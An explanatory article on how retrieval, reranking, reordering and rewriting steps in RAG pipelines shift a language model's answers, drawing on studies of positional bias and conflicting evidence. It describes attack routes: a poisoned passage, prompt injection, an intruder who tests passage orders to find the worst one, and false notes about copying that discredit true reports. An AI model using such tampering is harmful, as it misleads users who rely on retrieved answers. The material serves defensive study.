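# How the Order and Rewriting of Retrieved Text Can Manipulate a Language Model's Answers

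## How retrieved text reaches the model

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents for text relevant to a question and adds that text to a language model's prompt. The model then writes its answer from the prompt. Developers use RAG mainly because a model's own knowledge stops at the date of its training, and because readers can check the answer against the retrieved text.

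After the search, software usually reorders the results, discards most of them, sometimes shortens or replaces the rest, and formats the text as a prompt for the model. Any of these steps can change the answer, even when the model, the question and the stored documents stay the same. An attacker can exploit this, and a default setting can cause the same damage by accident.

### One question and five passages

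Suppose a traveler asks an assistant, "What city is the Eiffel Tower in?" The assistant's search returns five passages, one of which is false.

| Passage | Text | Source | Year | Retriever's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The Eiffel Tower stands on the Champ de Mars in Paris, France. | Encyclopedia | 2019 | 0.82 |
| B | The Eiffel Tower stands in the center of Madrid, Spain. | Travel blog | 2026 | 0.79 |
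| C | The Eiffel Tower is 330 meters tall and has three levels for visitors. | Ticket seller | 2024 | 0.74 |
| D | Paris opened the Eiffel Tower for the World's Fair of 1889. | History site | 2015 | 0.71 |
| E | A half-size replica of the Eiffel Tower stands in Las Vegas. | Hotel page | 2022 | 0.66 |

Passages A and D contain the answer. C and E are distractors, passages that look relevant to the question but do not contain the answer. B originally named Paris, but someone changed it to Madrid. Madrid is the foil, the specific wrong answer that the altered passage supports. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) made the same swap to test how a small model handles tampered evidence.

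### From the search to the prompt

*Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as two rounds of selection. From a collection of N documents, n go on to a second ranking, and k of those reach the model that answers. In the paper's experiments, n was 10 and k was 5.

The retriever is the component that searches the collection and returns the passages that best match the question. Many retrievers turn the question and every passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, and score a passage by how closely the two vectors point the same way:

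sim(q, d) = (e_q · e_d) / (‖e_q‖ ‖e_d‖)

Here e_q is the question's vector and e_d the passage's. Fasolino's retriever worked this way and passed on the three highest-scoring passages. The score measures resemblance, not truth, so B can score just below A because the two sentences are nearly identical. Low-scoring passages are dropped at this point, and so is the rest of each document, since retrievers usually return excerpts. If the travel blog later admitted that its post was a joke, the retriever may not pass that admission on to the model.

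A second model, the reranker, then re-scores and reorders the retrieved passages. It usually uses more computation than the first retrieval step and assesses their relevance to the question more closely. A reranker is one kind of postprocessor, a step between retrieval and the prompt that filters, reorders or changes passages. The *Node Postprocessor* guide for LlamaIndex, an open-source framework for building such workflows, describes a postprocessor as taking a list of scored passages and returning another. Developers can write their own in a few lines, and the interface doesn't require the returned passages to match the originals.

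LlamaIndex's *Node Postprocessor Modules* page lists its ready-made postprocessors, and its *PII* reference page prints their source code. One reranker shows a language model up to ten passages at a time, and the model returns the numbers of the relevant ones, each with a relevance score from 1 to 10. These scores replace the retriever's, and any passage the model leaves out is dropped, however well the retriever scored it. When there are more than ten passages, the model scores each batch without seeing the others, and the software then sorts all the scores together as though they came from a single comparison. Suppose the reranker gives passage A a 9, B an 8, D a 7, C a 4 and E a 2.

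Score filters are simpler. They delete every passage that scores below a threshold, and the documentation's example threshold of 0.7 would remove E based on its retriever score. Postprocessors run in the order the developer lists them, according to a guide on Mintlify. If the same filter runs after the reranker, which scores passages from 1 to 10, it removes nothing because every score is above 0.7.

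Time weighting can overturn a ranking altogether. Despite the name, LlamaIndex's version ignores the date of publication and looks at when the workflow last returned a passage. It adds a bonus to the existing score:

new score = old score + (1 − 0.99)^h

where h is the number of hours since the last use and 0.99 is the default decay. A passage that the workflow has never returned gets the full bonus of 1. Take the retriever's scores, and assume that the store keeps its timestamps between queries. If the workflow returned A an hour ago and has never returned B, A ends up with 0.83 and B with 1.79. By default the step keeps only one passage, so the model would read B and nothing else. The documentation does say that this step favors information no query has returned yet. A developer who wanted fresh news might not expect it to work this way.

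Without time weighting, the reranker's order of A, B, D, C, E stands. The cutoff (top k) keeps only the first k passages in the ranking. With k = 3, the workflow keeps A, B and D, and the prompt contains no record that C and E existed or that D scored three points higher than C. With k = 1, only A would remain and the false passage would do no harm, but A scored only one point higher than B for relevance.

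Some workflows then reorder the remaining passages. LlamaIndex's long-context reordering puts the strongest passages at the two ends of the list and the weakest in the middle, to allow for positional bias, a model's tendency to weigh text differently depending on where it appears in the input. Five passages ranked 1 to 5 come out as 1, 3, 5, 4, 2, and six come out as 2, 4, 6, 5, 3, 1. The best passage therefore comes first when the count is odd and last when it is even. The three remaining passages here come out as A, D, B, so the false passage is now last and the order no longer matches the ranking.

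A rewriter is a postprocessor that replaces passages with new text, such as a summary or a compressed version. LlamaIndex has one that needs no language model and replaces a passage's text with the contents of a chosen metadata field (information stored alongside the text). In LlamaIndex's *Metadata Replacement + Node Sentence Window* example, the retriever scores single sentences, and the software then replaces each retrieved sentence with a window of text that includes, by default, five sentences on either side. Up to ten of the eleven sentences in a window therefore reach the model because they are near a high-scoring sentence, regardless of their own scores. In the example, this method found an answer about Atlantic ocean currents in a climate report, while ordinary excerpts, at the same cutoff of two, gave none. But the window can also include a false sentence that sits near a relevant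 one. The metadata field may also hold a summary, in which case the model receives that instead of the original passage and misses any details the summary left out.

Prompt assembly joins the remaining passages into one string. The code on LlamaIndex's *Refine* reference page includes each passage's text and any metadata meant for the model, but omits the scores. Whether source names and dates are included depends on the framework. By default, LlamaIndex adds metadata such as file names to the text that the model reads, according to its *Defining and Customizing Documents* page, though developers can hide chosen fields. In LangChain, another framework, the function *create_stuff_documents_chain* passes on only the page content by default. If an encyclopedia places the tower in Paris and a travel blog places it in Madrid, LlamaIndex's default includes those source labels in the prompt, provided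 somebody stored them, while LangChain's gives the model only the two contradictory sentences.

A system must also choose what to do when the retrieved passages don't all fit in one prompt. LlamaIndex's *Response Synthesizer* guide describes a default mode that puts as many passages as fit into one prompt and, if any are left over, has the model revise its first answer using the rest. Another mode cuts the passages until they fit. A third has the model answer from each batch separately and then feeds those answers back in as if they were passages, so the final call may contain none of the original text.

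The prompt surrounds the retrieved passages with an instruction. LlamaIndex's default wording, reproduced on its *Chat Prompts Customization* page, asks for an answer from "the context information and not prior knowledge". For chat models, it also forbids phrases such as "Based on the context", so a traveler who reads "Madrid" gets no hint that the city came from a retrieved passage. The page also shows that changing the instruction can change the answer. When the collection held only an essay by the programmer Paul Graham, the workflow replied to "Who is Joe Biden?" that the provided information held no details about him. After the developers told the model to always answer, it gave a short biography.

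The last component is the generator, the language model that reads the final passages and produces the answer or action. It receives the passages as a string of text in some order. Unless the model cites its sources, the output doesn't even show which passage the answer came from.

### What it means for a workflow to believe something

Saying that the assistant "believed" passage B is useful in an experiment only if "believed" has a definition that someone can check from outside. A workflow "believes" that the tower stands in Madrid if it answers "Madrid" or acts accordingly, for instance by booking the traveler a hotel there. To find out whether altered text caused this, an experimenter also needs the model's closed-book answer to the same question, given with no retrieved text, and its answer from the untouched passages, in which B still names Paris.

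Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, build the closed-book comparison into their main measure. They first collect the questions that a model answers correctly without documents. Then they edit one assertion in a passage so that it supports a foil, and compute

misleading rate = (collected questions on which the answer matches the foil and not the true answer) / (all collected questions)

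The sum excludes questions that the model would have got wrong anyway, and an answer that names both cities does not count as misled. Fasolino uses a different baseline and counts only runs in which the model answered correctly from clean passages. He also tracks adoption, which means the model repeats a value that exists only in altered text. A model can adopt a value in this sense without believing it, as in "One passage says Madrid, but the tower is in Paris."

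The two baselines differ often enough to make both useful. Fasolino's generator, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, was right in 83.7% of runs with no context and in 77.6% with clean retrieved context. When asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, it named the San Francisco 49ers from memory but replied "Not enough information" when given passages. With three true but irrelevant passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. Fasolino's prompt told the model to answer only from the context, and it did so. The closed-book runs necessarily used a different instruction, so the six-point gap is not a strict comparison. Without the clean-passage answers, an experimenter would have blamed some of those failures on tampering.

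Zhou and colleagues say that their method measures a change in behavior, and that different outputs do not show whether the model has lost a stored fact or how it weighed memory against the text. In one of their cases, the model answered with the video game *Tomb Raider* when it had no retrieved text, and the edited passage supported *Uncharted*. Given that passage, the model still answered *Tomb Raider* when the instruction allowed it to rely on its own knowledge, but answered *Uncharted* when the instruction gave the documents priority. Because only the instruction changed, "belief" here better describes the workflow than the model.

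### Who or what can shift the answer

An outsider may control a single document. In the threat model of *DenialRAG* (2026), the operator controls the retriever, the generator and the system prompt, but the collection includes text from public websites, third parties and internal contributors. The owner of the travel blog can write whatever they like in passage B. They can state a falsehood, phrase it to resemble the questions people ask, or add a prompt injection, which is text meant to make a model treat it as an instruction instead of data. They cannot edit the encyclopedia, raise the cutoff or directly move B up the list. The same words have to rank high enough to reach the generator and then influence its answer. Yin and colleagues stress that an edit meant to influence the answer can make the document lose its place in the ranking.

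Someone who controls a step between the retriever and the prompt does not have this problem. Fasolino's adversary can rewrite passages after retrieval, for example through a compromised cache or text-rendering component, but cannot retrain the generator, alter the index or change which passages the search returns. Even so, if the intruder changes "Paris" to "Madrid" in passage A, the false claim keeps the top rank, source name and date of a genuine encyclopedia entry. An intruder who controlled the reranker could promote B and drop A and D without changing any text, though Fasolino did not test this case.

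Researchers have studied these positions unevenly. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 64 papers on attacks by where each attack first acts. In 42 of them, the attack begins by planting content before retrieval. Five cover attacks that manipulate retrieval itself, and one covers an attack that exploits the context after retrieval. The remaining 16 cover attempts to extract private data. There is therefore much more evidence about what an outsider's document can do than about tampering at later stages.

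The third cause is a legitimate processing step that distorts the retrieved text by accident. Like an intruder, it can change order, selection or wording, depending on where it sits. It isn't designed to promote a particular false answer and cannot adapt to a defense, but it will repeat its error on every question that meets the same conditions. One example is time weighting that leaves only B in the prompt. LlamaIndex also offers a step that sorts passages by date and removes older ones that closely resemble a newer one. A dates from 2019 and B from 2026, and their wording is almost identical, so this step could well delete A, the true passage, as an outdated copy of B, the false one.

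That step also seems to have a bug. The code computes the passages' vectors in their original order, but looks them up by position in the date-sorted list. Unless the passages arrive in date order, it can delete one passage because a different one resembled the newer text. A scan for suspicious wording wouldn't catch this, because every passage is still as its author wrote it.

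## How the order of passages changes the answer

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early measurement of how much the order of passages matters. The researchers took 2,655 queries that people had typed into Google and gave each model 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages per query. Exactly one passage contained the answer, and the others were distractors that a retriever had scored as highly relevant. The researchers then changed only the position of the passage with the answer.

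Accuracy was lowest when the useful passage was in the middle of the input. With 20 passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8% of the questions correctly when the useful passage came first, 53.8% when it was in the middle and 63.2% when it came last. With no passages at all, it answered 56.1% correctly, slightly more than when the useful passage was in the middle. Versions of the same models with longer context windows did no better on the same inputs. In a second task, the models only had to look up a random identifier in a list of pairs. Several of them still did worst when the identifier was in the middle, though Claude-1.3 was almost perfect at every position.

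Those models are several generations old, and their scores are now mostly of historical interest. The standard that Liu and colleagues proposed is still useful. Anyone who claims that a model uses its whole input should show that its accuracy is nearly the same at the best and worst positions for the relevant passage.

### Where the bias comes from

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention passes information between tokens. In most text generators, causal masking limits each token to information from itself and earlier tokens. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that this restriction favors the start of the text and that the effect grows with the number of layers.

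A text of three tokens is enough to see why. Let every token average equally over whatever it can see, which is how Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, models a network before training. After one layer, the last token consists of equal thirds. In the second layer it averages three tokens that are already mixtures, and the first token is part of all three. The first token's share is now (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3, or 61%, while the second has 28% and the last only 11%. For a long text and H layers, Chowdhury derives the density of influence at each point as

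ρ(x) = (ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!

where x is 0 at the start of the text and 1 at the end. With one layer this is flat. With more layers it climbs without limit near the start and falls to zero at the end.

The account so far leaves out residual connections, which explain why real models do attend to the end of the text. These connections add what attention collects to a token's existing content, so each token keeps part of that content at every layer. If each layer in the three-token example takes half of a token's content from the previous layer and half from the attention average, the shares after two layers are 32%, 24% and 44%, and the middle token is now the weakest. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) adds a third factor, positional encodings, which mark where each token stands and often favor recent text as well. Across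 30 combinations of model and dataset, the paper's calculated profile of influence was 0.09 away from the measured one on a standard distance between distributions, compared with 0.62 for Wu and colleagues' version, which has no residual connections.

Chowdhury also found the U shape in real networks with random weights. In an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model, tokens at both ends had far more influence on the output than tokens in the middle, and removing the positional encoding hardly changed this pattern. The trained version still had the U, along with spikes at the boundaries between documents. This suggests that ordinary training does not remove the bias, although Chowdhury doesn't claim that it is impossible to remove. Influence measures how far a small change to a token would move the output, rather than how accurate the output is, and a model can find an answer in a spot with low influence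 if the answer is clear enough.

### The best position depends on the model

Because some forces favor the first passage and others the last, the theory doesn't settle which end a given model favors. Hutter, Rau and colleagues (2025), in *Lost but Not Only in the Middle*, tested four models with the correct passage at every position in lists of 5 and 10 passages. With five passages and distractors that closely matched the question, Llama 2 7B did 12.45% worse when the correct passage came last than when it came first. Solar, a model of similar age, did 2.72% worse, while Mixtral did 6.81% better with the correct passage last. An operator who tunes the order for one model and later switches to another could therefore get worse answers even with the same retriever.

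When Hutter and colleagues replaced the close distractors with random passages, the effect of moving the correct passage from first to last place shrank to under 2% for all three models. Position mattered mainly when another passage competed with the correct one. It also mattered less with 10 passages than with 5, which would not be expected if input length alone caused the problem. On one dataset of questions that need facts from several documents, Llama 2 did best with the correct passage in the second to fourth of five places, the reverse of the U-shaped pattern in which models do best when it comes first or last.

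Hutter and colleagues also looked at attention inside TinyLlama, the smallest of the four models. When the passage holding the answer was placed among random ones, it usually received the most attention if the model answered correctly, but most of the attention went to the first passage if the model answered wrongly. That fits a bias toward the start, though they are wary of treating attention as the cause.

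Other experiments have found average effects ranging from large to barely visible. *The Powerless Noise* (2026) reran an earlier study on two old models, Llama 2 and MPT, and found that accuracy was highest with the correct passage next to the question and lowest with it in the middle. *Who is in the Spotlight* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a U-shaped pattern, with the lowest results in the middle, in systems that retrieve images as well as text. The dip deepened as the number of retrieved items grew. But *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki, 2025) reported exact-match scores of 54.5% with the relevant passages at the beginning of a five-passage list, 53.9% in the middle and 55.7% at the end. In the same study, adding a single distractor to questions that need two facts cut performance by more than 26%.

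The type of model may partly explain that flat result. Iratni and colleagues' main experiments used Flan-T5-XL, an encoder-decoder model, which reads its input without causal masking. Liu and colleagues had already found that such models were fairly steady on inputs no longer than those they were trained on.

### Distractors benefit from good positions too

Most of these experiments move a useful passage among less useful ones and measure how accuracy changes. *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) examines how position changes the effect of distractors, and then whether these position effects matter with the lists that real retrievers return.

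For this they needed a number for how distracting a passage is, and they took one from earlier work by Amiraz and colleagues. The model gets a question q and a single passage p that lacks the answer. The prompt tells it to answer from the passage or, if the passage has no answer, to output "NO-RESPONSE". The distracting effect is the probability that the model fails to abstain:

DE_q(p) = 1 − p_LLM(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

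A score near 0 means the model almost always abstains when the passage doesn't contain the answer, and a score near 1 means it almost always draws an answer from the passage anyway. Cuconasu and colleagues call a passage a hard distractor if it scores above 0.8 and a weak one if it scores below 0.2. The score depends on the passage, the question and the model, so a hard distractor for one model may be a weak one for another.

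They first ran controlled tests on Qwen 2.5 7B with ten passages. When they moved one relevant passage among weak distractors, accuracy followed the familiar U-shaped pattern, higher with the passage at the beginning or end than in the middle, with a spread of several points. Then they moved one hard distractor among weak ones, with no relevant passage in the list, and measured how often the model answered when it should have abstained. It answered 36–44% of the time with the hard distractor at the beginning or end, and 28–34% with it in the middle, so the positions that strengthen the effect of a relevant passage also strengthen that of a misleading one. The weak distractors still reduced the effect considerably, since the model answers more than 80% of the time when a hard distractor is the only passage in the prompt.

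Both kinds of passage then went into the same five-passage list. With the relevant passage first and only weak distractors after it, accuracy was 80.8%. A hard distractor in third place lowered it to 75.1%, and one in fifth place lowered it to 72.9%. When the relevant passage was fourth, however, a hard distractor lowered accuracy slightly more in third place than in fifth.

In one of their cases, the question is when the United States last hosted the Olympics. The expected answer is 2002, and the second of five passages lists the 2002 Winter Games in Salt Lake City. Another passage, from an article on the Summer Olympics, correctly states that the country hosted those Games in 1996. It has a distracting effect of 0.98. When this passage was in fifth place, the model answered 1996. When it was in third place, with the relevant passage still in second, the model answered 2002. The wording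 of the passages was the same both times, and none of them contains a false statement about past Games.

Cuconasu and colleagues then tested real retrieval on 500 questions from each of three public datasets. They retrieved passages by keyword matching (BM25) or vector similarity (BGE), with and without a reranker. With vector retrieval, more than 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor in the top ten passages. The better pipelines retrieved greater numbers of both relevant and distracting passages, since a good distractor looks relevant to a retriever for the same reasons it looks relevant to the generator.

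They arranged the top five passages in five ways for each of four models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with vector retrieval and a reranker.

| Arrangement | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In ranked order | 68.5 | 65.8 | 69.1 | 74.3 |
| In reverse, best passage next to the question | 71.3 | 68.0 | 69.6 | 74.4 |
| Shuffled at random | 71.0 | 66.7 | 69.9 | 74.6 |
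| Best passages where relevant ones help most | 71.7 | 67.3 | 69.6 | 74.3 |
| Best passages where distractors harm least | 70.8 | 66.2 | 69.3 | 75.5 |

No arrangement differed significantly from the random shuffle with any model or retrieval pipeline. Cuconasu and colleagues attribute this to the two effects canceling out. Moving top-ranked passages into the favored slots puts relevant passages there, but it also puts hard distractors there, because they rank near the top too. LlamaIndex's long-context reordering has the same problem. In the Eiffel Tower example, it put the true encyclopedia passage at one end of the list and the false Madrid passage at the other.

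### The same five passages in 120 orders

In *Stable-RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3 and Qwen3 models the same top five retrieved passages in different orders. Five passages can be arranged in 120 ways. The settings left almost no randomness in the models' choice of words, but answers still varied widely between orders, even when the passage with the answer stayed first and only the other four moved.

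The researchers fixed the correct passage in one position for 1,000 questions, reordered the rest, and measured the perturbation success rate, which is the proportion of reorderings that produced a wrong answer. In an ordinary RAG setup, the rate was 50.8% with the correct passage first, 71.4% with it second, 81.9% third, 85.5% fourth and 84.4% fifth.

Under that definition, the rate could be the share of questions that the model gets wrong in at least one order, or the share of all orders that give a wrong answer. The first reading fits the rest of the paper better. If four orders in five gave wrong answers, shuffling the passages would sharply lower average accuracy, but across seven methods and three datasets, a random shuffle lowered Llama 3 8B's score by only 0.3 to 5.7 points compared with the original order. Neither reading excludes questions that the model gets wrong in every order,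 so order alone may not account for all of the 50.8%.

The rates also don't follow a U, as they are lowest in first position and stay high at the end. The position of the question in the prompt may partly explain this. Zhang and colleagues put the question before the passages, so the first passage is closest to it. Cuconasu and colleagues put the question after the passages, and Qwen 2.5 did best with the relevant passage last. Closeness to the question would explain both results, but not that of GPT-3.5-Turbo, which did best with the relevant passage farthest from the question. The pattern also hardly changed when Liu and colleagues put the question both before and after the passages.

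Larger models in the Qwen3 family were less sensitive to order than smaller ones, but order still affected them. Zhang and colleagues also recorded each model's internal state just before it began to answer. The states from different orders were mixed together in the early layers but separated into groups in the later layers, and the orders in one group mostly led to the same answer. A question with 120 orders might have only a few groups.

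Their remedy uses these groups. For each training question, software runs the model on all 120 orders, sorts the internal states into clusters, and has the model write only one answer per cluster, which saves most of the writing and checking. It then builds pairs of a better and a worse answer. If some orders gave the right answer and others a wrong one, the most common right answer is the better one. If every order failed although a passage contained the answer, the right answer is preferred to "I don't know", and if no passage contained it, "I don't know" is preferred to the most common wrong answer. Direct preference optimization then trains the model on these pairs, raising the probability of the better answer in each. For Llama 3 8B, average accuracy over three datasets and two retrievers rose from 45.7% to 52.3%. The perturbation success rate fell from 50.8% to 28.3% with the correct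 passage first, but only from 84.4% to 73.0% with it last. Some of the gain comes from preference training in general. On one dataset, the same training without the order-based pairs raised accuracy from 40.8% to 44.8%, and the full method reached 48.1%. The simpler version did better in one of the six comparisons.

Two other papers found similar instability. *Rank4Gen* (2026) tried every order of lists containing only relevant passages, and performance still varied substantially, so distractors cannot fully explain the instability. *Towards Order Fairness* (2026) found that two common reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, made a model's answers less consistent across orders. Order also matters when passages contradict one another, although *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) found only a 2.1-point gap for the recent Qwen3.5-9B, which was not statistically significant.

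### Average-case and worst-case sensitivity

Cuconasu and colleagues found that the order of passages barely matters, while Zhang and colleagues found that it matters a great deal. Both can be right because they count different things. Suppose a model answers each of 100 test questions twice, with the same passages in a different order each time.

| | Right with order 2 | Wrong with order 2 |
|---|---|---|
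| **Right with order 1** | 50 | 20 |
| **Wrong with order 1** | 20 | 10 |

Each order gets 70 questions right. A developer who compares the two scores sees no difference and concludes that order is irrelevant. Yet 40 questions changed outcome, 20 in each direction. Shuffling at random also gives about 70. But someone who knew the outcomes and could choose the order separately for each question could pick the failing order wherever there is one. Only the 50 questions that are right both ways would survive. (Somebody well-meaning with the same knowledge could get 90.)

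This gives two definitions. Let c_i(π) be 1 if the model answers question i correctly under the ordering rule π, and 0 otherwise. A rule here means something like "keep the ranking" or "reverse it". With N questions, the accuracy of a rule is

a(π) = (1/N) Σ_i c_i(π)

Average-case order sensitivity is the gap between the best and the worst rule when the same rule applies to every question:

average-case sensitivity = max_π a(π) − min_π a(π)

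Worst-case order sensitivity is what a person who chooses the rule question by question can take away from the average:

worst-case sensitivity = mean_π a(π) − (1/N) Σ_i min_π c_i(π)

In the example, the first is 0 and the second is 70 − 50 = 20 points. The gap between them can be much wider when there are more possible orders. Five passages can be arranged in 120 orders. Suppose there are 120 questions with five passages each, and the model fails each question under exactly one order, which is different for every question. Under any fixed order, the model then answers 119 of the 120 questions correctly, or 99.2%. Someone who chooses the order separately for each question can reduce the score to zero.

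Cuconasu and colleagues' table reports average-case measurements, because each arrangement applies to the whole test. The gap between best and worst position that Liu and colleagues proposed is also an average-case measurement. Zhang and colleagues' perturbation success rate, on its more plausible reading, is a worst-case measurement, while the small losses from shuffling in the same paper are average-case, so their own results contain both sides of the apparent conflict. An average doesn't show how many answers flipped. To find that out, a tester has to run the same passages in several orders and compare the answers one by one.

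Flips also make the averages unreliable on small tests. In the example, if each of the 40 unstable questions were equally likely to favor either order, chance alone would typically separate the two scores by about 6 points (the square root of 40 is 6.3), and about one test in twenty would show a gap of more than 12. *Lost in the Evidence?* (2026), which tried to reproduce earlier findings on passage order with current models, found that small sets of questions could hide or exaggerate an ordering effect. Its solution is to draw many subsets of different sizes, find how many questions it takes for the trend to stabilize, and use that many from then on. The study also re-examined a recent industry experiment and traced discrepancies to limited coverage of topics and the use of language models as judges.

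Cuconasu and colleagues also used a language model as a judge, although they report that a second judge gave comparable results. Their sample of 1,500 questions is better than most. But if 40% of outcomes flipped between two orders, a test of that size could not reliably detect a difference below about 3 points, and the largest difference from the random shuffle in their table is 2.5 points. Their result rules out a large average effect for those models, but not a small one. *Lost in the Evidence?* also found that the effects of order and of the number of passages depend strongly on the retriever's quality and the choice of model, so the result may not hold for a different pipeline.

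Which measure an operator should care about depends on who or what sets the order. The average-case figure describes the harm from a default reordering step, which applies one rule to every question without testing how the order affects the answer, and from an intruder who shuffles passages blindly. The worst-case figure applies to an intruder who controls the reranker or a later postprocessor and can test orders in advance on the same generator or a close copy. Finding the worst order of five passages takes at most 120 trial runs per question. With ten passages, testing every order would take more than 3.6 million runs, so the intruder would have to sample or guess.

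An intruder who can only reorder the retrieved passages can make the model answer wrongly, but not necessarily with the wrong answer they want. The owner of a single web page has even less control because they can't reorder the passages at all. A reranker built on a language model can also have its own positional bias, which may be the opposite of the generator's.

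## Which passage a model believes when passages disagree

In the Eiffel Tower example, three passages reach the generator. A and D place the tower in Paris, and B places it in Madrid. The sentences alone don't show which claim is true, so the answer can depend on which passage comes first, how many passages make the same claim, whether those passages have separate origins, whom they are attributed to, and what the model would have answered without any passages. A processing step can change all of these except the last without editing a factual sentence.

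### Which passage comes first

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, built GroupQA, a dataset of such disagreements. It has 1,635 yes-or-no questions on contested topics, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 web documents, about nine per question. GPT-4o wrote the questions. Naphade searched Google for each claim and its denial, had two language models label which side each document supports, and kept only questions with documents on both sides. The tested models saw one paragraph from each document, without its web address or date.

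Naphade gave each model one passage for each side, then swapped their order. The models kept their closed-book answer more often when the passage that agreed with it came first. For Llama 3.1 70B, the difference was 3.5%.

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) found much larger order effects in some models and almost none in others. The study gave 13 models fictional scenarios in which two sources disagree, for instance about a schedule or a location. Most of these conflicts have no correct answer, so the benchmark measures how much a model's choices shift when one feature changes. Moving a report from second place to first made InternVL3.5-14B choose it 39.4 percentage points more often and Qwen3.5-27B 43.7 points less often. The shifts for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-6 Sol were 2.3 and 0.2 points. Adding irrelevant text to the prompt cut Qwen3.5-27B's order effect by more than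 half.

Giving more weight to the first passage can be sensible, because a decent retriever puts the most relevant passages first, though the most relevant passage isn't always true. *CORD* (2024) found that training a model on shuffled passages can make it unlearn this hint and give worse answers. In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), the prompt described the documents as ranked. Early documents influenced the answer more when the ranking was real, but influence was spread evenly when the list was shuffled. That suggests these models were responding to the documents themselves and not to their positions.

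### How many passages repeat the claim

Naphade also tested repetition, using only passages that contradicted the model's closed-book answer. In one condition the passages came from different documents, and in the other they were a GPT-4o model's paraphrases of a single document. The table shows how often the answer flipped and how many passages a flip took on average.

| Model | Flipped by distinct documents | Flipped by paraphrases | Distinct documents needed | Paraphrases needed |
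|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

With only one or two passages, distinct documents persuaded Llama 3.1 70B more often than paraphrases did, but paraphrases became more persuasive as the number of passages grew. Naphade concludes that models respond to how often a claim appears and don't account for whether its sources are independent.

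The design doesn't fully support that conclusion. GroupQA averages fewer than five documents per side of a question, while a paraphraser can produce any number of passages. The labeling models also rated three quarters of the dataset as weak evidence, and one "No" document about the diamond industry is only a bibliography entry. Several clean paraphrases of one clear passage might influence a model's answer more than these distinct documents do, even if repetition itself had no effect. The reason hardly matters to an attacker, since rewording one page is much easier than finding several sources.

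Repetition had less effect when the model started with one passage for each side. All the models needed more evidence to change their answer. Distinct documents became more persuasive than paraphrases for Llama 3.1 70B, but the smaller models still responded more to paraphrases in some cases. Real searches on a disputed question often return both sides, so the flip rates in the table probably overstate the effect of repetition on such questions.

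The effect varies by model. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) repeated statements in a simulated news feed, then asked models to rate them alongside new ones. Gemma-3-4b rated the repeated statements as more true, but GPT-5-nano did not and was mildly skeptical of them.

### Copies and independent reports

Repetition should count when the reports are independent. Suppose the tower is in either Paris or Madrid, both are equally likely at first, and each report is right 65% of the time. One report for Madrid multiplies the odds of Madrid by 0.65/0.35, or 1.86, which raises its probability to 65%. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 1.86³, or 6.4, and raise the probability to 86%. If the second and third reports are copies of the first, the probability stays at 65%.

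Many real cases fall in between, because a journalist may copy part of a story and check the rest. If a second report copies the first with probability c and is otherwise independent, and each is right with probability r, then agreement between them multiplies the odds by a further

(c + (1 − c)r) / (c + (1 − c)(1 − r))

With r = 0.65, this is 1.86 when c is 0, 1.22 when c is 0.5, and 1 when c is 1. An instruction to count each source only once treats every case as if c were 1, so it can discard real evidence. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested that instruction in artificial worlds with the same 65% reliability and four levels of dependence, where the correct probability could be calculated exactly. Following the instruction more closely did not always bring estimates closer to the correct probability.

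Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested how models treat copies. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, attributed reports of the claims to invented outlets, and asked four models whether each claim was true. No passage contradicted the claims, so they were easier to accept than they would be in a real dispute. The table shows the percentage of false claims that each model accepted.

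| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| Three identical copies, one outlet | 0 | 62 | 100 | 61 |
| Three identical copies, three outlets | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| Three different wordings, three outlets | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Three identical copies, with a note that they are one source | 74 | 82 | 79 | 0 |

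The models responded to different cues. The number of outlet names swayed Llama 3.2, while both repetition and the number of outlets swayed phi4. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any claim after a single report. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim when a note said that the copies came from one source. This was an overreaction, because it had accepted 64% of the claims based on a single report, and the note didn't make that report any weaker. It also rejected true claims when given the note. When the researchers described three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, its acceptance rate fell from 100% to 36%. An intruder could therefore use a false note about copying to discredit genuine reports.

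More copies didn't always help. Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three.

Zhang, Jiang and Lu found that several recent models distinguish copies from independent evidence when the text states where each report came from. Repeating a report changed GPT-5.4's choice by 2.7 points, and having a second speaker pass on the same observation changed it by 1.3. Giving the second speaker an observation of their own changed it by 75 points. Claude Opus 4.7 distinguished less sharply, with shifts of 17.3, 9.7 and 27 points for the same three changes. For GPT-6 Sol, repeating a report moved the choice 23 points away from the repeated claim, while a separate observation moved it 42.3 points toward the claim.

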